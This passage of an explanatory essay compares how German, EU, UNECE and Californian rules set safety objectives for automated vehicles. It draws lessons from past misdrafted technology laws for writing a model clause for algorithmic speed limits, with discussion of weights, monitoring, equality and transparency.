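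The wording doesn't settle which programmer is right. The provision on ranking refers to "harm" to legal interests, while the one on personal characteristics refers to lives in "danger". A lawyer could argue that a chance of two in a million is not yet harm to life, so only the property counts. The implementing rules, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), require the car to weigh the risks to all the legal interests affected. That suggests the size of a risk matters, but the rules don't specify how much property damage is equivalent to a given risk to life.

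### What else does the German law leave open?

The Act also doesn't specify whether the number of people at risk matters. For example, swerving might expose one cyclist to a 10 percent chance of death, while braking exposes each of five people at a bus stop to a 3 percent chance. Swerving would then cause 0.10 expected deaths and braking 0.15, so a program that minimises total expected deaths would swerve. A program that minimises the highest risk to any one person would brake, because 3 percent is lower than 10 percent.

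Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, criticise this gap. They think the Act probably follows the German Constitutional Court, which has rejected offsetting one life against another, but they want a clear statement. The Act doesn't define "personal characteristic", so they also ask whether crossing the road illegally counts as one. They think the public sector should answer these questions, not companies. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* calls the German approach the "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas and criticises Germany's aim to be a model for other countries.

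The Act leaves open whether a car may put its passengers first when it can save their lives only by endangering someone outside. Under the implementing rules, the car may not rank that person's protection below the passengers'. A manufacturer therefore can't attract customers by promising that its cars will always put passengers first.

Dilemmas of this kind are rare, and the rules also govern ordinary driving. They require the car to give the highest priority to the safety of everyone on or near the road. Read literally, this applies to every choice of speed, so the car should always go a little slower. A stricter provision requires the federal motor authority to revoke a vehicle's permit if its operation could impair the "safety and ease" of traffic, or if danger to life or limb can't be ruled out. Some danger remains whenever a car moves, and a car driving at 5 km/h impairs the ease of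 traffic, so an optimising program could find no speed that satisfies both conditions.

Officials avoid this result by reading the words sensibly. In German criminal law, for example, "danger" to life generally means something close to a near miss. The rules themselves are more realistic about approving an operating area, where the car must not endanger people significantly beyond the usual risk from local traffic. This standard is less demanding than Britain's because it compares the car with existing drivers in the same place, including careless ones.

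Some German provisions are precise enough to program. When the car predicts what other vehicles will do, it must assume they can brake at up to 10 metres per second squared. This is the quantity B that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety leaves for regulators to set. When the car has to give way, it must stay more than three seconds from a collision with whoever has priority. The manufacturer may depart from the three-second limit if it justifies and documents the departure.

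German law also covers the car behind the stopped van. If the car can continue only by breaking a traffic law, it must put itself into the safest available state and suggest a manoeuvre to a human "technical supervisor", who can approve it remotely. At a solid line, the car would therefore wait for the supervisor's approval before crossing. The car must also reject any manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people. This rule could have helped when a human assistant wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals, provided the software detected the danger. The law does not specify how long a wait justifies crossing the line.

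The government's simpler solution for traffic rules that are too complex for software was to keep automated vehicles out of places where those rules apply. In its reasons for the bill, it mentions level crossings without barriers and junctions with farm and forest tracks as places that might be unsuitable. This protects safety but reduces access, mostly for people in the countryside, where the government expected automated vehicles to be especially useful.

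### A number in a European footnote

In August 2022 the European Commission adopted Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. At first it applied only to vehicles built in small series. The regulation requires vehicles to be free of unreasonable safety risks and repeats Germany's ban on weighting lives by personal characteristics. The manufacturer proposes its own criteria for an acceptable level of risk, taking account of accident data and the performance of carefully driven manual vehicles. National authorities then examine the manufacturer's evidence.

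A footnote to the regulation suggests a criterion of 10<sup>−7</sup> deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. At an average of 50 km/h, that is one death in 500 million kilometres, compared with about one in 146 million on American roads in 2025. The criterion is only indicative, and a manufacturer may use another method if it can show that the risk is reasonable.

This is the closest any of these laws comes to a numerical objective, and it matters that the figure is per hour. If a car slowed from 50 to 25 km/h on average and its risk per kilometre stayed the same, its deaths per hour would halve, although each trip would be just as dangerous for its passengers. Time spent in traffic jams would also lower the figure. This weakness has a limited effect because the number is a threshold, so a manufacturer that has met it gains nothing under the regulation by lowering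 the figure further.

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe has also developed a regulation. According to the Department for Transport, it requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, as in Britain. Most of the requirements the department lists concern the manufacturer's processes. A manufacturer needs a safety management system, which includes monitoring its cars in use, and a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe, with evidence for each claim. In June 2026 the department still described the regulation as a draft and expected it to take effect in early 2027 if it was adopted.

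### American law

US federal law has no comparable benchmark. Since 1966 it has defined vehicle safety as protection against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, and its standards have traditionally covered equipment such as brakes and lights, not driving decisions such as when to overtake. Cooper and Levy noted that manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. Under California's 2018 deployment rules, the manufacturer certifies that its technology is designed to obey traffic law, except when breaking it is necessary to make people safer. This resembles the decision in *Tedla v. Ellman*, but the rules don't specify how much safer the violation must be. The manufacturer also certifies that it has tested the vehicles and is satisfied that they are safe. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend a permit if it finds an unreasonable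 risk, as it did with Cruise in 2023. A second agency, the Public Utilities Commission, licenses passenger services. From July 2026, a California statute lets police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

### Does any of these laws give the car something to minimise?

Sorting the main provisions by type shows how the laws divide the work:

| Law | Outcome target | Conduct standard | Constraint | Process duty |
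|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | As safe as careful and competent drivers, and safer roads overall | Ten draft principles | Drive only in authorised places and conditions | Keep the vehicle up to the self-driving test |
| Germany | No significant danger beyond usual local traffic | React appropriately to unexpected events | No weighting of lives by personal characteristics | Submit a safety concept and a catalogue of tests |
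| European Union | 10<sup>−7</sup> deaths per hour, as a suggestion | Drive without unreasonable risk | No weighting of lives by personal characteristics | Justify the criteria for acceptable risk |
| California | None in numbers | Obey traffic law unless breaking it is safer | Drive only in the approved area | Certify that tests show the vehicle is safe |

None of these laws and principles gives the vehicle a single quantity to minimise. The outcome targets are thresholds, and most of them apply to a fleet or a type of vehicle. The provisions that seem to call for a minimum, such as Britain's sixth principle and Germany's priority for safety, appear alongside others that assume the car will move.

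A program that has to meet several separate requirements can't get a perfect score by avoiding crashes at the expense of everything else, and a regulator who finds that one test is easy to game still has the others. The laws also allow for revision. Once Britain has a statement of safety principles, the transport secretary can propose a revised version, which takes effect after 40 days unless either House objects. This partly answers Klass's objection that lawmakers need to revise their goals as they learn what those goals mean in practice.

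But companies still choose how their vehicles weigh safety against travel time. Suppose two robotaxi companies pass the same British tests. One programs its cars to slow to 20 km/h beside a row of parked vans, and the other to 30. Both might count as careful and competent, though they put very different values on a passenger's time. A minimum standard also gives a company no legal reason to exceed it. If better sensors made its cars safer, the company could make them drive faster until the risk was back at the permitted level.

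Germany comes closest to letting officials check how automated vehicles trade risk against travel time. Under rules from the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport, manufacturers must give the federal motor authority access to their software and algorithms on request. Officials might be able to use this access to find out how much risk the software allows to save a minute, but German law contains no figure to compare it with.

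## What should a legal drafter write?

A legislature that wanted to decide how much risk a car may take to save time would have to state purposes, measures and weights in a form a program can use. Drafters of technology laws have often chosen the wrong words even when only people had to apply them, and some of those mistakes would be worse in a machine's objective.

### Laws that missed their purpose

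*The Governance Misspecification Problem* applies the distinction between ideal, design and revealed specifications to legislation. The revealed specification is the law as officials and courts enforce it. Governance misspecification occurs when a law relies unsuccessfully on a proxy term or metric. The article borrows the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's example of a ban on vehicles in a park. If the only purpose is to keep out diesel fumes, the ban needlessly excludes electric cars. If the purpose is to prevent loud music, the ban doesn't stop somebody from carrying in a speaker.

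Nevada made this kind of mistake in 2011, when it passed the first American law on driverless cars. The law covered cars that used "artificial intelligence" to drive themselves, and defined that term as using computers to make a machine duplicate or mimic human behaviour. Commentators soon noticed that ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance fitted the definition. The legislature had to repeal the law and write a more detailed one to avoid effectively banning most new models.

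The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 failed because its definition was too narrow. Record companies and makers of recording equipment had argued for years about whether people could legally copy music at home. Congress settled on a compromise in which people could make as many copies as they liked, but the price of digital copying equipment would include a royalty and the equipment had to block digital copies of copies.

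Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common in homes, so it described in great detail the "digital audio recording devices" that the Act covered. A device counted only if it could copy a "digital musical recording", and the definition of that term excluded any object that also held computer programs. A computer's hard drive therefore didn't qualify as a digital musical recording, even if it held music.

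The tape recorders never caught on. Diamond Multimedia began selling the Rio, a portable MP3 player that copied files from a computer's hard drive, and the record industry sued because it lacked the required copy protection. In *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* (O'Scannlain, 1999), the appeals court held that the Rio wasn't a digital audio recording device, because it could copy music only from a hard drive. The judges recognised that the ruling would "effectively eviscerate the Act", since any manufacturer could escape the law by passing music through a computer. But they thought the wording left them no choice, even though a Senate report had recorded what Congress wanted. The Act had become obsolete in less than seven years. According to *I'm in Love with My Car and the Digital Audio Recording Device*, a law firm's blog post, a later court applied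 the same exclusion to car stereos that copied CDs onto a hard drive.

A proxy can also work well at first and then fail. In 1991, American export controls defined a supercomputer as a computer that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. The government raised the threshold six times between 1994 and 2000, to 85,000 million. By then, no threshold would have worked, because buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. The measure still stayed in force until 2006.

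### Which advice helps an optimiser?

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* advises drafters to use fewer proxies, acknowledge the ones they use, state the law's purpose in its text, review it regularly and update it quickly. Some of this advice helps a court far more than it helps a program.

A drafter can use a purpose clause to tell judges to interpret every other provision in a way that serves the purpose. With such a clause, the judges in the Rio case might have found a reason to cover the player, although the article concedes there is little evidence on whether purpose clauses work. The clause can't guide a program that minimises a formula, because the purpose isn't a term in the formula. It is still useful to the engineers who write the formula and to the official who has to decide whether to switch the program off.

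The advice to use fewer proxies may need reversing. The Sherman Act, an American competition law, prohibits contracts and combinations "in restraint of trade", and courts have worked out what that means. An optimiser can't use a phrase like that until someone replaces it with measurable quantities. It often needs more proxies than a court would, because it can sacrifice any good that its objective doesn't measure. Labelling a quantity as a proxy reminds officials that it isn't the real goal, but the optimiser still optimises it.

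Reviewing a standard and updating it quickly helps whether courts or programs apply it, but a program may exploit a mistake much faster than people do. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia modified its chips to comply and kept selling them there, and the Commerce Department took a year to announce a ban on the modified versions. On Interstate 24, the 67 controllers make about 193,000 decisions a day, or 70 million a year, so a mistake in their objective could affect millions of decisions before an annual review. Most of the checking therefore has to happen before the program starts.

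### A drafting procedure

A drafter could work through nine steps:

1. **State the purpose in words.** Officials need it to recognise a bad result that scores well.
2. **List the goods that the program can affect, including those that nobody means to sacrifice.** One way to find them is to imagine the most extreme decisions available and ask who would complain. A speed limit of zero would bring complaints from commuters and ambulance crews, and a limit of 300 km/h from pedestrians and people who live beside the road.
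3. **Define the harm and how to measure it.** For crashes, this means deciding how to count injuries of different severity, whether fault matters, and which people and places to include.
4. **Fix the weights, or name the body that will set them and give it a deadline.** Otherwise the engineers will have to choose.
5. **Add constraints.** The drafter should check that at least one action satisfies all of them in every situation.
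6. **Name the conditions in which the objective applies, and what happens outside them.** A formula fitted to ordinary traffic is a poor guide to a flooded road.
7. **Test the program before using it.** Engineers can run it on simulated copies of real roads and show legislators the resulting limits. The government can then pay outsiders to find ways of scoring well that defeat the purpose. It should pay according to the harm that each loophole could cause, because a fixed fee would encourage people to report trivial ones.
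8. **Monitor quantities outside the objective.** The drafter should choose these in advance, since the program's own score won't reveal damage to them.
9. **Provide for suspension, correction and review.** The law should name who can stop the program, what applies in the meantime and when the legislature will reconsider it.

Monitoring also requires something to compare the results with. Casey and Niblett point out that researchers in the bail study could detect needless detention only because some judges were more lenient than others. A program that decides every case the same way removes that variation, so lawmakers may have to introduce some at random. A county could do this by bringing in automated speed limits one district at a time, in random order.

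The drafter should also write a clear test for when an official may suspend a limit. Casey and Niblett warn that a program's correct result may look wrong to people when it relies on a connection they didn't expect. Overriding every surprising limit would therefore remove much of the program's benefit, but officials still need to intervene sometimes to correct its mistakes.

### A model clause

The following clause is for a county that wants a program to set limits for all its traffic. Schedule A lists the roads, Schedule B the values, and Schedule C an ordinary fixed limit for each road.

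> 1. The purpose of this section is to let people travel promptly while reducing deaths and injuries.
> 2. For Schedule A roads, the program must choose the speed limits with the lowest expected total cost, at Schedule B values, counting:
>    - deaths and injuries to anyone travelling in the county, by any means and regardless of fault;
>    - time that travellers lose or save compared with the fixed limits, and the loss to people who give up trips;
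>    - pollution and noise.
> 3. The program may set only limits from 30 to 110 km/h.
> 4. The program must not choose limits if it predicts that they would cause more deaths or serious injuries among pedestrians or cyclists in any district than the fixed limits would.
> 5. The fixed limits apply if sensors fail or conditions differ from those in which the agency has tested the program.
> 6. Every three months, the agency must publish deaths and injuries by district and type of road user, trips by each means of travel, and ambulance response times.
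> 7. The agency must suspend the program if the evidence shows that it is defeating the purpose of this section. The fixed limits then apply until the agency has corrected the fault.
> 8. The agency must set the Schedule B values after public consultation and revise them together every two years. Either house of the legislature may reject them within 40 days.
> 9. Drivers must drive reasonably, whatever the limit.

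The fixed limits provide a fallback, and they also ensure that the program always has at least one choice that satisfies the protection for pedestrians and cyclists, because that protection only rules out choices that would cause more injuries than the fixed limits.

### Does the clause prevent the known failures?

The program can't set a limit of zero, because the lowest permitted limit is 30 km/h. It is also unlikely to choose 30 everywhere, because lost time counts against that choice.

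The words about people who give up trips close a less obvious loophole. Suppose 1,000 people each make a half-hour trip. Lower speed limits lengthen it to 40 minutes, and 400 people stay at home. Total travel time falls from 500 hours to 400, which would count as a benefit under an objective that measured only travel time. But the 600 people who still travel lose 100 hours between them, and the other 400 lose trips they valued. Each of those 400 loses less than ten minutes' worth, because anyone who valued the trip more would still have gone.

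The clause uses total harm instead of a rate, so adding easy miles can't hide crashes. The invented fleet that lowered its crash rate by adding motorway miles also had two more crashes, which the clause would count. But totals tend to rise as a county's population grows, so the agency would have to allow for that growth in the quarterly figures before concluding that the program was at fault.

Shifting risk onto pedestrians is harder to prevent. If lower speed limits on a ring road would send drivers through a residential district, the program must reject those limits when it predicts that more pedestrians would be hurt there. But its forecast may be wrong, and the published figures might not show this quickly. Suppose the true average number of pedestrian injuries in a district rises from 20 a year to 30. If the agency acts on a count of 29 or more, which keeps the chance of a false alarm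 below 5 percent, it has only about a 60 percent chance of noticing the rise in the first year.

Pedestrian injuries can also fall because a street has become so unpleasant that people stop walking there. This would count as a safety improvement under the clause, although the published number of walking trips might show that fewer people were walking.

The size of the districts also affects which speed limits the program can raise. If each street is its own district, the program can almost never raise a limit where people walk. If the whole county is one district, it can raise the limit on one street and offset the extra injuries by reducing injuries on another. Whoever draws the boundaries therefore decides how far the program can trade one pedestrian's safety for another's.

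The clause still fails when travellers move to more dangerous vehicles and the program doesn't foresee it. Automated cars would probably obey a lower limit more consistently than human drivers, so some of their passengers might start driving themselves. In the earlier example of 100 trips, slowing the automated cars raised total harm from 200 units to 250 because 30 people switched. The clause makes the program count all 250. But if the program predicts that only ten people will switch, it expects 150 units of harm and lowers the limit anyway. The agency can correct the forecast once it has data on trips, but people will already have been hurt by then. The clause also doesn't cover drivers who avoid the slower roads by taking a route through the next county.

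### What if legislators can't agree on the weights?

Legislators often settle on general wording because they disagree about what the law should require. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. For example, legislators may agree that regulation of an industry must be "feasible" or "reasonable", or provide a margin of safety, and leave the details to others. People can also agree on a particular result without agreeing on the theory behind it. They may support a 60 mph speed limit, and agree that a driver broke it, without having much of a theory of punishment.

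Sunstein argues that such agreements let people who disagree about basic values live together and treat each other with respect. His main subject is judges, and he accepts that abstract principles have a larger place in democratic politics. But he also quotes Justice Stephen Breyer, who said the US Sentencing Commission had relied on past practice because it couldn't work out a rational scale of punishments, as there were good arguments "pointing in opposite directions".

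A table of weights makes this kind of compromise difficult. A legislator who supports "drive reasonably" can believe that it means whatever she thinks is right. If the table values an hour at 20 dollars, she and her opponents both know what she is voting for.

One reply is to ask legislators for particular results instead of weights. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how people who disagree about an abstraction move to something more specific. Legislators could vote on the limits for 50 sample roads, and analysts could work out the weights that best fit those votes. But the votes may be inconsistent. Suppose the legislators choose 90 km/h both for the road in the worked example and for one twice as dangerous. The first vote implies that an hour is worth about 11.80 dollars, and the second about 23.60 dollars. A compromise value of 16.70 dollars would give the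 two roads limits that nobody voted for, about 96 and 84 km/h.

Another reply is to delegate the weights to an agency, as the model clause does. The legislature can then agree on general words, much as it does now. Casey and Niblett think agencies are the most likely public source of personalised law. The disagreement remains, but it is settled by officials whom voters can't remove directly, which is why the clause lets either house reject the values they set. Casey and Niblett also warn that if the agency buys its program from a private company, the company could use its knowledge of the code to benefit itself or its allies. For example, a navigation company that supplied the program could tell its own customers about new limits before anyone else.

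Lawmakers can also leave the standard to human judgment where they can't agree on an objective. Under the model clause, the program sets only the posted speed limit. Drivers must still slow down for a child on the pavement, and a court can still find that driving at the limit was careless. Software that controls a car's brakes allows much less human judgment.

### Equality, certainty and freedom

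Even a well-chosen objective may conflict with other legal values. In *A Normative Evaluation of Algorithmic Law*, Robinson (2017) assumes for the sake of argument that predictions are accurate, the goal is suitable and nobody games the system, and still finds reasons for caution.

Robinson begins with equality before the law. Ordinary laws already treat people differently, for example by imposing duties on company directors that other people don't have. Courts and scholars usually accept such differences if they are relevant to the law's purpose and unobjectionable. An algorithm's distinctions will nearly always be statistically relevant, so requiring relevance offers little protection. An algorithm can also discriminate without data on race if it uses something correlated with race, such as a postcode. He cites software used in Florida to predict crime, which wrongly identified black people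 as future offenders almost twice as often as white people.

His example of a speed-limit algorithm shows how much the choice of inputs matters. The algorithm uses 24 hours of the day, three types of weather, five types of road and three grades of driving history, which gives 1,080 possible limits. Removing driving history leaves 360, and everyone on the same road at the same time has the same limit. The model clause could leave out driving history too, since it sets limits for roads. Careful drivers would then have to drive more slowly because of careless ones. The limits could still treat neighbourhoods unequally, for instance if the police recorded injuries more thoroughly in some districts than in others.

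Robinson considers the threat to certainty less serious than it first appears. A driver who sees the current limit knows exactly what to do, possibly better than someone who has to interpret a statute. But nobody can know how future data will change the limits, and even gradual changes affect long-term plans. Someone may buy a house because the drive to work takes 30 minutes, and a few years later the drive may take 40. A program that never updated its predictions would be more predictable, but it would become less accurate, and lawmakers would have to replace it periodically.

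Robinson's objection about freedom concerns people the program misclassifies. If a prediction is 99 percent accurate and a law relies on it to restrict 100,000 drivers, about 1,000 of them lose a freedom for no good reason. Ordinary laws also restrict people who would do no harm, and often many more of them. But he argues that a restriction on a small group is easier to pass because it affects few voters. Legislators could, for example, limit the property rights of people an algorithm rates as likely to steal, though they would never do this to everyone.

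Restrictions based on past behaviour can also be hard to escape. Robinson imagines a surgeon whose low rating limits her to simple operations, so she never gets the experience that would raise it. A driver whose record restricted him to quiet roads would be in a similar position. In 2004, New Zealand passed a law that hides some convictions after seven years without further offences. Lawmakers could set a similar time limit on the driving records that an algorithm may use.

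Casey and Niblett answer that such dangers come from reckless lawmaking, not from the technology. Robinson replies that the recklessness comes from treating rights as a means to the best total outcome, which is the approach Casey and Niblett recommend. This disagreement matters less for a speed limit that applies to everyone on a road than for one based on a driver's record. Robinson thinks algorithmic law may suit regulation better than criminal law. Speed limits involve both, because breaking one can be an offence.

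### Should the weights be public?

If a government publishes its formula, people can look for ways to exploit it, but voters who can't see the formula can't tell whether the agency has put a very low value on their safety. Casey and Niblett think the public needs to see the human part of the process, including the objective, how lawmakers chose it, how engineers programmed it and selected the data, and audits of the results. They think the demand that algorithms explain their reasoning is misdirected, since judges' written reasons may also hide what influenced a decision.

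The law professor Saul Levmore explored a compromise for tax. The government fixes the content of a law in advance but doesn't reveal it until people have acted. Taxpayers can't search it for loopholes, and the government can't change it afterwards to punish someone it dislikes. But people must act without knowing the law, so this works best where evasion is a greater problem than uncertainty. A speed limit can't be kept secret in this way, because drivers need to know it when they choose their speed.

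Publishing the weights in the model clause would carry little risk. A driver who knows the official value of an hour can't use it to change the limit on a road. The data are easier to manipulate. If the program counts pedestrians, ten residents who want slower traffic could each walk past the counter 20 times a day and add 200 to the daily count. The agency could publish the weights but keep the location of some counters secret. It could also deposit a sealed list of those locations with an auditor and publish the list after a year, so that it couldn't later choose the counters that gave the most convenient results.

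Companies are more likely than drivers to gain from knowing a formula. If a robotaxi company knew which 50 streets a regulator would use for a safety test, it could tune its cars to those streets. The regulator could publish the weights and the types of street, then choose the streets at random on the day of the test.

An agency that can revise the weights quickly can fix a mistake before it does much harm. But if it could change the value of time right after a fatal crash, it would be open to the hindsight and political pressure that Casey and Niblett hope to avoid by committing the government in advance. The model clause therefore lets the agency suspend a faulty program at any time, but allows it to change the weights only every two years and after consultation.

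It must also revise the values of time, deaths and injuries together. If it raised the value of time by 3 percent a year and left the other two unchanged, the best speed in the worked example would rise from 100 to about 115 km/h in 23 years, even though no legislator had voted for faster traffic.
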